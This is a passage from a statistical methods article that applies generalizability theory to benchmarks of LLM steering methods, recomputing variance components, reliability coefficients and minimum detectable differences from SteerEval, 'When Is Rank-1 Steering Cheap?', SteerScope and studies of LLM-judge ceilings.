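| Three-shot prompting | 3.02 (−0.49) | 3.22 (−0.23) | 3.12 (0.71) | 3.12 |
| PCA | 1.78 (0.28) | 1.49 (0.05) | 0.07 (−0.33) | 1.11 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 (0.64) | 2.85 (0.55) | 0.09 (−1.18) | 1.98 |
| RePS | 3.02 (0.08) | 2.72 (−0.16) | 1.92 (0.07) | 2.56 |
| Average | 2.76 | 2.70 | 1.67 | 2.37 |

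(The level averages that Xu and colleagues give in their text for DiffMean and RePS are lower. They match averages over four domains, including a separate one on reasoning patterns, whereas the overall averages in the same text use three.)

With five methods and three levels, the mean squares are

$$\begin{aligned}
MS_m &= \tfrac{3}{4}\,(0.726^2 + 0.746^2 + 1.261^2 + 0.392^2 + 0.182^2) = 2.145 \\
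MS_l &= \tfrac{5}{2}\,(0.383^2 + 0.325^2 + 0.708^2) = 1.884 \\
MS_{ml} &= \tfrac{1}{8}\,(3.982) = 0.498
\end{aligned}$$

where 3.982 is the sum of the squared numbers in brackets, more than half of it from DiffMean. The estimators from the G-study section then give

$$\hat\sigma^2_{ml,e} = 0.498 \qquad \hat\sigma^2_m = \frac{2.145 - 0.498}{3} = 0.549 \qquad \hat\sigma^2_l = \frac{1.884 - 0.498}{5} = 0.277$$

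If the three levels are a random sample of possible levels, the generalizability coefficients for a benchmark with one level and for one with three are

$$E\rho^2_{1} = \frac{0.549}{0.549 + 0.498} = 0.52 \qquad\qquad E\rho^2_{3} = \frac{0.549}{0.549 + 0.498/3} = 0.77$$

With eight degrees of freedom, the minimum detectable difference for three levels is $2.31\sqrt{2 \times 0.166} = 1.33$ points. Three-shot prompting leads DiffMean by 1.14, so on this analysis even that gap could be due to the choice of levels.

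The same calculation for Llama starts from these averages:

| | L1 | L2 | L3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 2.85 | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.90 |
| Three-shot prompting | 3.33 | 3.50 | 3.21 | 3.35 |
| PCA | 1.57 | 1.62 | 0.13 | 1.11 |
| DiffMean | 2.68 | 2.83 | 0.16 | 1.89 |
| RePS | 2.87 | 2.78 | 1.00 | 2.22 |
| Average | 2.66 | 2.77 | 1.44 | 2.29 |

The squared deviations of the method averages add up to 3.047, so $MS_m = \frac34 \times 3.047 = 2.285$. Those of the level averages add up to 1.083, so $MS_l = \frac52 \times 1.083 = 2.708$. The remaining squared deviations add up to 2.866, so $MS_{ml} = \frac18 \times 2.866 = 0.358$. The method component is (2.285 − 0.358)/3 = 0.642, and the level component is (2.708 − 0.358)/5 = 0.470. The results for all three models are below.

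| | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 0.549 | 0.587 | 0.642 |
| Level | 0.277 | 0.287 | 0.470 |
| Method × level, with residual | 0.498 | 0.513 | 0.358 |
| Eρ² for one level | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Eρ² for three levels | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The interaction is smaller for Llama mainly because DiffMean departs less from the overall pattern. DiffMean contributes about 1.2 to the sum of squares for Llama, compared with 2.1 for Gemma. With eight degrees of freedom for each estimate, the difference between 0.498 for Gemma and 0.358 for Llama could easily be due to chance.

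When people say that fine-grained control is harder, they often mean the level component. Xu and colleagues conclude that control often degrades at finer levels. Their data show this for the added vectors, but prompting on Gemma scored slightly higher at L3 than at L1. The drop in the bottom row of the table comes entirely from the three activation-based methods, so a benchmark of prompting methods alone would have shown no drop.

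### Why the levels should be fixed

If L1, L2 and L3 were a random sample of levels, it's hard to say what larger set they would represent. A second edition of SteerEval would have new concepts and questions but the same three levels. *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* discusses a similar case in TIMSS, an international study of schools. TIMSS samples new schools and teachers every four years, but one of its scales always has the same four questions, so an investigator could treat those questions as fixed.

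With levels fixed, differences between methods at particular levels are no longer error. They become part of what the benchmark is meant to measure. The error has to come from something else that varies, and in the published table that can only be the domains. Averaging each method over the three levels within each domain gives, for Gemma:

| | Language features | Personality | Sentiment | Average |
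|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 2.99 | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.10 |
| Three-shot prompting | 2.98 | 3.28 | 3.10 | 3.12 |
| PCA | 1.17 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| DiffMean | 1.97 | 2.08 | 1.89 | 1.98 |
| RePS | 2.33 | 2.88 | 2.46 | 2.56 |

$MS_m$ is still 2.145, because the method averages are the same and there are again three columns. But the methods keep almost the same distances from one another in every domain, so the interaction mean square is only 0.242/8 = 0.030. The method component is then (2.145 − 0.030)/3 = 0.705, the relative error variance is 0.030/3 = 0.010, and

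$$E\rho^2 = \frac{0.705}{0.705 + 0.010} = 0.99$$

The observed variance between the method averages is 0.715 in both analyses. With random levels, 0.549 of it counts as real differences and 0.166 as error. With fixed levels, 0.705 counts as real differences and 0.010 as error. Fixing the levels also lowers the minimum detectable difference from 1.33 to 0.33 points, which is small enough to separate prompting from RePS and RePS from DiffMean. Qwen and Llama also have coefficients of 0.99 or higher with fixed levels.

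Three domains are a weak basis for an error estimate, and adding the fourth, reasoning patterns, raises the interaction mean square from 0.030 to 0.083. Three-shot prompting leads RePS by 0.40 to 0.65 points in the first three domains but by 1.59 in reasoning patterns. The coefficient is still 0.97 because the differences between methods are so large, but the minimum detectable difference rises to 0.44.

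### The same methods at each level

A coefficient of 0.99 says that the ranking by average score is reliable. The average gives each level a weight of one third, and few users want such a mix. *Measuring medical students’ professional competencies in a problem-based curriculum* recommends a separate G-study for each condition of a fixed facet when the conditions are not exchangeable. That describes these levels well. For Gemma, with domains again as the random facet, the separate analyses give:

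| | L1 | L2 | L3 | Average of the levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method component | 0.284 | 0.465 | 2.327 | 0.705 |
| Relative error variance | 0.015 | 0.041 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Eρ² | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Minimum detectable difference | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The method component is eight times as large at L3 as at L1, so L3 largely determines the overall ranking. Someone who wants a model to sound enthusiastic, but doesn't care which words it uses, would learn little from that ranking.

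At L1, the coefficient of 0.95 depends on a single weak method, PCA, which scores 1.78. The other four methods score between 2.96 and 3.02. Without PCA, the estimated method component is slightly negative (−0.009), so SteerEval's published averages can't rank the other four on Gemma. This tie may not hold elsewhere. With reasoning patterns included, the same four methods range from 2.76 for DiffMean to 3.16 for three-shot prompting. On Qwen and Llama, three-shot prompting leads the best activation-based method at L1 by 0.29 and 0.46 points.

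DiffMean's average falls from 3.00 at L1 to 0.09 at L3, where the unsteered model averages 0.07. Its overall average of 1.98 obscures the fact that it is competitive at L1 and L2 but barely differs from the unsteered model at L3. The steering factors help explain the drop. In the personality domain, the search on the validation questions selected factors between 3 and 7 at L1, but at L3 it selected 1, the lowest value reported, for seven of the eight concepts. Presumably no factor produced the required wording, so the search selected the weakest intervention because it did the least harm to the other ratings.

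A constant vector seems poorly suited to such a task because it pushes the model in the same direction at every token, whereas "(i.e.," has to appear once in the right place. But RePS uses the same kind of intervention and averages 1.92 at L3 on Gemma, so how the vector is trained matters too.

The harmonic mean understates how far the order changes. Here are the concept ratings alone, again for Gemma and averaged over domains:

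| | L1 | L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 2.66 | 2.76 |
| Three-shot prompting | 2.67 | 2.81 |
| DiffMean | 3.02 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.10 | 2.02 |

In all three domains, RePS has a higher concept rating than both prompting methods at L1 and a lower rating than both at L3. Prompting's better instruction and fluency ratings make up for its lower concept ratings at L1. *RealControlBench* (2026), which also tests agents, similarly finds that existing methods often fail to produce the intended behavior consistently when fine-grained control is needed.

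### What the averages leave out

Each published average combines eight concepts, 30 questions per concept and one judge, so several components from the full model are mixed together.

| Source of variance | Where it ends up | Data that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that suit particular concepts | In the error, divided by 8 | An average for each method and concept |
| Methods that suit particular test prompts | In the error, divided by 240 | The ratings of each reply |
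| Chance in generation | In the error, divided by 240 | Two replies to some of the questions |
| A judge that favors one method | In the method component | A second judge's ratings of the same replies |

The averages do give a rough upper limit for the method-by-concept component. At L2, the interaction mean square between methods and domains is 0.122. If all of it came from the choice of eight concepts, the component would be 8 × 0.122, or about 1.0. The same calculation gives 0.35 at L1 and 0.21 at L3. These limits are imprecise, but they suggest that a benchmark designer should worry most about the number of concepts at L2.

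Nothing similar is possible for the judge, because GPT-4.1 mini would probably favor the same methods in every domain.

Xu and colleagues released the dataset under an open license, so anyone can generate new replies to the same questions and score them with several judges. Analyzing the ratings behind the published averages would take less work and would immediately separate the first two components. Based on the concept numbers, each L1 concept appears to have its own L2 and L3 versions. If so, an investigator could follow 24 targets through all three levels and check whether the methods fail on the same ones at L3.

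### Checking L3 targets with a program

Many L3 targets are exact strings, such as "hooray", "self-authored" or "(i.e.,", and others are counts, formats or punctuation patterns. The instructions for generating them require every target to be verifiable by a program through keyword search or pattern matching, although a few of the examples in those instructions break the rule, including a food-related metaphor. Most L3 concepts therefore don't need an LLM judge for the concept rating.

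Xu and colleagues used the judge anyway, with the same instruction as at the other levels. Under that instruction, the judge gives a 4 only if the concept is the dominant theme of the text, and a 2 if it is mentioned in passing. A reply about tax returns that contains one "hooray" could therefore get a 2 even though it fully meets the target.

The published averages show that the judge often gave such intermediate ratings. In language features at L3, zero-shot prompting on Gemma averaged 2.85 for concept and 3.21 for the harmonic mean, a difference of 0.36. A reply's harmonic mean can't exceed its concept rating if that rating is 0 or 4, and can exceed it by at most one point if the rating is 1, 2 or 3. At least a third of the replies must therefore have had a concept rating of 1, 2 or 3, assuming that Xu and colleagues computed the harmonic mean for each reply, as their figures suggest.

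Some of those replies may have missed part of a target, such as a minimum count. Others probably met it and lost points for not making it the main theme, in which case prompting is better at L3 than its score implies. The same explanation doesn't work for DiffMean, whose average concept rating of 0.09 means that at most 9% of its replies were rated above zero.

Xu and colleagues also compared the judge's concept ratings with human ratings of 432 replies. Quadratic weighted kappa, an index of agreement that penalizes large disagreements most, was 0.83 at L1, 0.84 at L2 and 0.92 at L3. The researchers attribute the higher agreement at L3 to clearer targets. Another reason is that L3 has many obvious zeros, because the unsteered model, PCA and DiffMean almost never produce the required wording. The judge and the human raters can agree on those zeros even if they rate a reply with a single "hooray"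 differently.

Other researchers already use programs to check similar targets. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) scores steering methods by how often replies obey format instructions from IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check. Models met between 6.8% and 11.9% of these constraints even with neither an instruction nor steering, so a benchmark should always report the unsteered pass rate. *UniSteer* (2026) uses instructions with up to five or ten constraints and counts a reply as a success only if it obeys every constraint that a rule can check. This is stricter than SteerEval's single target, and a reply that misses one of these constraints scores the same as a reply that misses them all.

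Scoring the concept with a program at L3 removes the judge's error from that score, but a model could pass by adding "hooray" to the end of an unrelated reply. The benchmark would still need judges for instruction and fluency, and it should report the program's pass rate separately from the judges' ratings.

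## Measuring the effect of concepts and test prompts

A method's score at any specification level also depends on which concepts and test prompts the benchmark contains. The resulting variation has four components, and only two of them can change how methods rank. Researchers often group all four together as unreliability across inputs.

| Component | Example | Effect on a ranking | Effect on an absolute claim |
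|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | Every method struggles to make the model apathetic | None | Adds error |
| $mc$ | An added vector struggles with the Golden Gate Bridge, and prompting doesn't | Adds error | Adds error |
| $p{:}c$ | No method can work cooking into one request for computer code | None | Adds error |
| $mp{:}c$ | An added vector ruins the reply to one particular request | Adds error | Adds error |

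"None" assumes that all the methods face the same concepts and test prompts.

### An estimate from published scores

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* contains enough data for a rough estimate of the two concept components. It covers 20 concepts on Gemma-3-27B. An LLM judge rated replies to 100 questions per concept for concept expression and coherence, each from 0 to 100, and the score is the average of the two. The paper gives this score for the best of five steering prompts and for the best added vector from a search over layers and steering factors. Here are six of the concepts:

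| Concept | Best steering prompt | Best added vector | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 93.6 | 92.9 | 0.7 |
| Hallucinating | 92.1 | 91.3 | 0.8 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 90.2 | 81.9 | 8.3 |
| Evil | 87.0 | 79.8 | 7.2 |
| Sycophantic | 83.9 | 84.8 | −0.9 |
| Apathetic | 76.4 | 74.2 | 2.2 |
| Average of all 20 | 89.3 | 87.2 | 2.1 |

Analysis of variance on all 20 concepts gives variance components of 22.3 for concepts, 2.1 for methods, and 3.0 for the interaction together with the residual. Concepts are the largest source of variance, as Jafari, Xue and Salim also report for MetaSteer. Because both methods were tested on the same concepts, the standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{2 \times 3.0/20} \approx 0.55$, and prompting's lead of 2.1 points is clear. If each method had been tested on a separate list of 20 concepts, the standard error would have been about 1.6,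 and the same lead could easily have been due to chance.

More than half of the interaction comes from two concepts, the Golden Gate Bridge and evil. Some of the interaction may be due to the test prompts, because each score is an average over 100 questions. A method-by-prompt effect with a standard deviation of 17 points would produce an interaction of 3.0 by itself. Checking this would require the scores for individual questions.

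The result also depends on using the best of the five steering prompts. The average score of all five is 1.2 points below the best vector's, with a standard error of 0.9.

### Steerability as a slope

The early evidence on test prompts comes from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested one steering method on 40 datasets, nearly all from a collection of multiple-choice questions written by language models. Each dataset covers one behavior, such as seeking power or preferring small immediate rewards. A typical question asks whether the model would make a certain statement, with "Yes" and "No" labeled A and B in random order.

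The method was contrastive activation addition, a form of DiffMean that compares the activations at the answer that shows the behavior with those at the answer that doesn't. They added the vector at seven strengths $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how far the model preferred the answer showing the behavior:

$$m(\lambda) = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token, before the scores become probabilities. *Steerability* is the slope of the straight line that best fits $m$ against $\lambda$. Because the seven strengths are symmetrical around zero, the slope is simply

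$$s = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\, m(\lambda_k)}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_k \lambda_k\, m(\lambda_k)$$

This measure suits a variance analysis unusually well. A dataset's slope is exactly the average of its questions' slopes, and those slopes contain no noise from a judge or from sampling replies because they are computed from logits. Differences between questions in the same dataset are therefore real differences in how that vector affects the model's answers.

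In every dataset, steerability varied widely between questions and was negative for some, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the behavior. Tan and colleagues call such questions anti-steerable. In several datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable.

A negative slope may leave the answer unchanged, so steering didn't necessarily reverse half of the answers. If we ignore all other tokens, the logit difference is the log-odds of the answer showing the behavior, so lowering it from 8 to 6 lowers the probability only from nearly 100% to 99.8%. A benchmark should therefore report how many answers change as well as the slope.

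Part of the variation came from the answer format rather than the behavior. In one dataset about accepting new goals, the vector worked better when the answer showing the behavior was B, and in a dataset about self-awareness it worked better when that answer was A. Some datasets had a similar bias towards "Yes" or "No". Suppose the slope is 1.0 when the answer showing the behavior is B and −0.2 when it is A. If the questions are split evenly between the two, the average slope is 0.4 and half the questions are anti-steerable only because of answer position. Tan and colleagues found this bias even though they had balanced the answer positions in the training data. Balancing the test set stops the bias from distorting the average, and treating answer position as a fixed facet would show how large the bias is. Such biases explained much of the variance between questions in some datasets, but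 in others most of the variance remained unexplained.

### Is steerability a property of the dataset?

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second model. The datasets' steerability on Llama-2-7B and on Qwen-1.5-14B had a rank correlation of 0.769, which fell to 0.586 when they built the vector under one set of instructions and tested it under another. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

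If the spread across datasets is similar in two models, the correlation between them estimates the share of the between-dataset variance that they have in common. By this rough estimate, the share is about three quarters in the first case and three fifths in the second. But both models received the same kind of vector, so a behavior that is hard for every method and one that is hard only for added vectors would both look like a property of the dataset. The study can't separate $c$ from $mc$, or $p{:}c$ from $mp{:}c$, because that requires at least two methods.

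The changed instructions were sentences such as "You believe you are being watched by humans", placed in the system prompt or before the question. Datasets that were easy to steer without them mostly stayed easy, with rank correlations of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Average steerability fell, especially for Qwen, but rank correlations don't reflect a drop that affects all datasets equally. Vectors tended to transfer less well when the instructions changed the unsteered model's behavior more, though this relationship was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen).

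### Geometric explanations

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines why one vector might help on some questions and hurt on others, using 36 of the same datasets on Llama-2-7B. It looks at the activation differences that are averaged to make the vector. If these differences point in many directions, their average represents each of them poorly.

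Let $u_i$ be the differences, each scaled to length 1, and let $\bar u$ be their average. The average cosine similarity between the differences and the steering direction is $\lVert \bar u \rVert$, and the variance of the differences around their average is $1 - \lVert \bar u \rVert^2$. Suppose half of the questions have differences in one direction and the other half in a direction 120° away. The average points midway between the two directions and has length 0.5. Each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the average, and the variance is 0.75.

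Braun found that datasets with higher cosine similarity were easier to steer reliably. The same was true of datasets in which the activations for the two answers were well separated along the steering direction, measured as the distance between their means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Braun also built vectors from seven types of training prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well and tended to succeed on the same datasets. Braun's explanation is that adding one constant vector is too simple an operation for many behaviors.

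*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* applies analysis of variance to the steering directions. For each of 20 concepts on three models, it crosses five pairs of opposing instructions (show the behavior, avoid it) with 100 questions. This gives 500 activation differences per concept and layer, each scaled to length 1. The paper calls the instruction pairs "prompts", but they are used to build the vector and aren't test prompts.

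Questions accounted for 42% of the directional variance, instruction pairs for 16%, and their interaction for 42%. These percentages are shares of the sum of squares, which depend on how many conditions each facet has. With 100 questions and five instruction pairs, questions would get 99/499, or about 20%, even if the directions were pure noise. Dividing by the degrees of freedom and solving for the components, as in a G-study, gives a different picture:

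| Source | Share of sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Share of variance components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 42% | 99 | 30.5% |
| Instruction pairs | 16% | 4 | 18.7% |
| Interaction, with residual | 42% | 396 | 50.8% |

The conversion is approximate because the published shares are averages over layers, concepts and models. Questions still matter more than instruction pairs, but the largest part of the disagreement is specific to individual combinations of question and instruction pair.

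The paper also defines a concept's *granularity* as the average cosine similarity between differences from the same question, divided by the average over all pairs of differences. A high value means the direction changes from question to question. Over the 60 combinations of concept and model, granularity had a rank correlation of −0.46 with the best steering score, which leaves most of the differences between concepts unexplained.

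If the geometric explanation is right, higher granularity should lower the scores of added vectors but not of prompting, which doesn't rely on a constant direction. The published scores for Gemma-3-27B allow a small test. Vectors average 85.8 on the ten concepts with the highest granularity and 88.6 on the other ten, while the best steering prompts average 89.1 and 89.5 on the same two groups. Prompting's lead is therefore 2.3 points larger on the high-granularity concepts, with a standard error of about 1.0. Twenty concepts are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that directional disagreement belongs mainly in $mc$, where it affects the ranking, and that something else makes apathy hard for both methods.

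### Changing the language of the test prompts

All of the English test prompts in a benchmark may share a feature that favors one method, and adding more English prompts wouldn't reveal it. Yang and colleagues tested for this in their benchmark, SteerScope, by translating the requests. They used 50 concepts and 20 requests per concept, with each request in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They kept each method's steering factor at the value that worked best in English.

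Their *retention* measure is the gain in harmonic-mean score over the unsteered model in the four other languages, divided by the gain in English:

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{\tfrac14\left(\Delta_{zh} + \Delta_{ko} + \Delta_{it} + \Delta_{es}\right)}{\Delta_{en}}$$

Each $\Delta$ compares steered and unsteered replies in the same language, so a model that is generally worse in Korean doesn't automatically get low retention. The table shows results for Gemma-2. A-PSR is a trained vector that acts at every layer and varies in strength from token to token.

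| | 2B: English | 2B: other | 2B: retention | 9B: English | 9B: other | 9B: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| DiffMean | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.03 | – | 0.21 | 0.26 | 1.23 |

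On the 2B model, LoReFT scores 0.03 higher than the steering prompt in English and 0.15 lower in the other languages. With the invented variance components from the G-study section, a test with 50 concepts and 20 test prompts per concept would have a minimum detectable difference of about 0.11, ignoring judge bias. The English lead could therefore be noise, but the deficit in the other languages would probably be real.

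Changing the language usually affects the concept in a reply less than it affects the reply's relevance and fluency. On the 2B model, DiffMean raised the concept rating by 0.31 with or without the change, but its loss of relevance to the request grew from 0.27 to 0.61 and its loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. GPT-4o mini rated all of these replies, so some of the change could come from how it rates damaged text in other languages.

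Retention is a ratio, so it can be high even when the gains are small. The linear probe has the highest retention in the table, but its gain of 0.26 in the other languages is about a quarter of the steering prompt's. Yang and colleagues leave the ratio out when the English gain is below 0.1, which removes the worst cases. Full fine-tuning covered only 13 of the 50 concepts on the 2B model, so its retention of 0.68 isn't strictly comparable with the others. The published figures average the four languages, so readers can't tell whether a method works in Spanish but fails in Korean. A benchmark meant for several languages should treat language as a fixed facet and report results for each language separately.

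### Why more test prompts can't replace more concepts

Leaving judges aside, the relative error variance has two terms:

$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{mc}}{n_c} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mp:c}}{n_c\, n_p}$$

Adding test prompts per concept shrinks only the second term. The table shows four ways to divide the 2,500 replies that AxBench scores for each method, including AxBench's own design of 500 concepts with five test prompts each. It uses the invented variance components from earlier, 0.06 for $mc$ and 0.10 for $mp{:}c$.

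| Concepts | Test prompts per concept | Relative error variance | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0.01204 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.00124 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.00016 | 0.04 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 0.00006 | 0.02 |

A benchmark with 100 concepts and five test prompts per concept has an error variance of 0.0008, while one with 50 concepts has an error variance of at least 0.0012, however many test prompts it uses.

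The same reasoning applies to AxBench's average score for prompting, which differed by 0.033 between two lists of 500 concepts. Most of the error in that comparison comes from differences in difficulty between the lists, so a gap smaller than 0.033 between prompting and LoReFT on the same list could still be real.

One test prompt per concept looks best in the table because it counts only test replies. Concepts also cost something. AxBench needs training examples for each one, and choosing among 14 steering factors on five prompts takes another 70 replies. If a new concept costs as much as $k$ test replies, the best number of test prompts per concept is

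$$n_p = \sqrt{k\,\frac{\sigma^2_{mp:c}}{\sigma^2_{mc}}}$$

With $k = 70$ and the same components, this gives about 11 test prompts per concept. For a prompting method that takes hardly any work per concept, one or two would be enough.

### Sampling concepts and test prompts

The number of concepts can be misleading if many of them are alike. Tan and colleagues drew three datasets at random from each category of persona questions and added those used in an earlier paper on the method. Their 40 datasets include five on self-awareness and three on whether the model would coordinate with copies of itself, other versions of itself, or other AI systems. A vector that works on one of these datasets will probably work on similar ones, so the 40 datasets provide less information than 40 unrelated ones would.

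A better plan is to group candidate concepts into families, draw families at random, and then draw one or two concepts from each. If more than one concept is drawn per family, family becomes a facet with concepts nested in it, and a bootstrap should resample whole families. Concepts the designer picked by hand belong in a separate group, since a behavior often becomes popular in papers because somebody managed to steer it. Concepts on which every method fails should stay in, unless the claim excludes them.

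For each concept, the investigator draws test prompts from the requests that the claim covers. Prompts used to choose a steering factor shouldn't count towards the score, and the unsteered model should answer every test prompt too.

A test prompt combines a request with a particular wording. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) separate the two by translating a prompt through a series of languages and back into English, which changes the wording but should keep the meaning. They then split the variance in a model's answers into a part due to what the user wants, a part due to phrasing, and a residual. A large share for what the user wants is a good sign in their study, but for steering scores it would be better if request and phrasing both had small shares, because a good method should work whatever the user asks and however they phrase it. Rewording a tenth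 of the requests would probably be enough to show whether a method fails on certain subjects or phrasings. Beyond that, adding a new request is more useful than rewording an old one or sampling another reply to it.

The table compares three pilot studies that could estimate the components. Each has four methods and 480 replies, again with true components of 0.06 and 0.10 and no judge error.

| Concepts | Test prompts per concept | Standard error for $mc$ | Standard error for $mp{:}c$ |
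|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.013 | 0.010 |

Thirty concepts with four test prompts each is a sensible default, since going to 60 concepts gains almost nothing and may double the amount of training. The pilot should include at least one prompting method and one added vector. In a pilot with only four variants of DiffMean, the methods would probably succeed and fail on the same concepts, so the $mc$ component would be too small for planning a benchmark that also includes prompting.

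## Measuring the effect of LLM judges and human raters

Sampling more concepts and test prompts doesn't correct for a judge that favors one of the methods. But most steering benchmarks, including AxBench, SteerEval and Yang and colleagues' SteerScope, rely on a single judge. How much this matters depends on how judges' ratings differ.

### Lenient judges and partial judges

Here are invented average scores from three judges who rated the same replies.

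| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Added vector | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Judge B scores every method 0.2 higher than judge A does. The two judges would disagree about whether the steering prompt reaches 1.3, but both score it 0.3 above fine-tuning. Such differences in overall leniency contribute to the judge component, $\sigma^2_j$, which adds only to absolute error. Judge C scores the steering prompt 0.1 lower than judge A does and fine-tuning 0.3 higher, which reverses the order of the two methods. Differences that vary by method in this way contribute to the method-by-judge component, $\sigma^2_{mj}$, which adds to relative error.

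On a bounded scale, a lenient judge can favor some methods and change the gaps between them, even if it applies the same standard to all. Suppose a judge overlooks small mistakes and gives a fluency of 2 where others give 1. A method that makes these mistakes gains a full point of fluency per reply, while a method that already writes flawlessly gains nothing. Leniency about fluency also doesn't help a reply without any trace of the concept, because its harmonic mean is zero whatever its fluency score.

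### The single-judge ceiling

With one judge, the relative error variance of the full design is

$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{mc}}{n_c} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mp:c}}{n_c n_p} + \sigma^2_{mj} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mcj}}{n_c} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mpj:c,e}}{n_c n_p}$$

The number of concepts divides every term except $\sigma^2_{mj}$. As the benchmark grows, the other terms shrink towards zero, which leaves

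$$E\rho^2 \to \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mj}} \qquad\qquad \text{MDD} \to 1.96\sqrt{2\,\sigma^2_{mj}}$$

The first limit is the single-judge ceiling. Adding test prompts to a fixed list of concepts doesn't reach even that ceiling, because the two terms divided only by $n_c$ remain. Anand notes that the result follows from standard D-study formulas, yet researchers usually respond to noisy evaluations by running more questions.

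With the invented components from the G-study section (0.040 for methods and 0.010 for methods and judges), the ceiling is 0.80 and the minimum detectable difference is at least 0.28 points. Two judges and only 20 concepts gave the same 0.28. On Gemma-2-9B, Yang and colleagues' best trained vector outscored the steering prompt by 0.15 in English. If the real component for methods and judges were close to 0.010, a lead of that size under one judge could be due to the choice of judge.

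The ceiling on a benchmark's generalizability coefficient can't be estimated with a single judge, because the estimated method component then includes the method-by-judge component. In this example, the method component would seem to be 0.050 instead of 0.040, and the calculated coefficient would approach 1 as concepts were added.

### Measured ceilings on chat benchmarks

Anand measured these ceilings with about 350,000 ratings of 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three public chat benchmarks and a fourth set. For the fourth set, Anand kept only questions that had separated a few systems well in a trial run, and used a slightly different list of systems. The table gives the ceilings for all nine judges and for the six left after removing the weak judge, the outdated judge and the duplicate.

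| Questions | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | 95% interval, six judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 0.71 to 0.90 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 0.86 to 0.95 |
| Selected questions | 0.746 | 0.929 | 0.89 to 0.95 |

None of the ceilings reaches 0.8 with nine judges, but three do with six, although the interval for AlpacaEval 2 is too wide to be sure that it is one of the three. A single judge from a sensible panel can therefore be enough to rank systems as different as these on well-chosen questions.

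The minimum detectable differences are less encouraging. With all nine judges in the universe, the smallest gap that a design with one judge and 30 questions could detect was 0.58 to 0.71 points on the public benchmarks and 1.24 on the selected questions, where scores are more spread out. Using all 80 MT-Bench questions would lower that benchmark's minimum only from 0.63 to 0.54. Confidence intervals computed by resampling only the questions were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

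Anand also collected 60 improvements from published papers and converted them to the same scale. The median was 0.28 points. The 17 MT-Bench improvements had a median of 0.17, and all were below 0.54, the smallest difference the full benchmark could detect. These improvements may still be real, because the 0.54 threshold reflects how differently judges treat 14 models. A paper that compares two versions of one model may have a smaller judge error, since a judge that favors the model's style would give both versions higher scores.

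Changing the judge's instructions raised the MT-Bench ceiling about as much as removing three judges did. Anand first used a general rubric for all four sets, then scored MT-Bench with its own instruction, 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the systems, questions and judges common to both versions, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the systems' share of the variance rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. The minimum detectable difference fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 points on a common scale, so most of the gain came from larger gaps between systems. Because all three changes were made together, it is unclear whether the finer scale alone would help a benchmark such as AxBench, which has three possible ratings.

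### What pairwise judging solves

Asking a judge which of two replies is better removes differences in how judges use a scale. Anand tested this by having four judges compare replies from 12 systems with those from a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. The single-judge ceiling was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000).

Anand concludes that the low ceilings belong to the rating of single replies and not to LLM judges as such. The data support this, but a ceiling of 0.986 doesn't mean that one judge can separate any two systems. The win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, and such large differences make the coefficient high. From the published method-by-judge component of 0.0011, the minimum detectable difference with one judge can't fall below

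$$1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.0011} \approx 0.09$$

or 9 percentage points, whatever the number of questions. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7 points.

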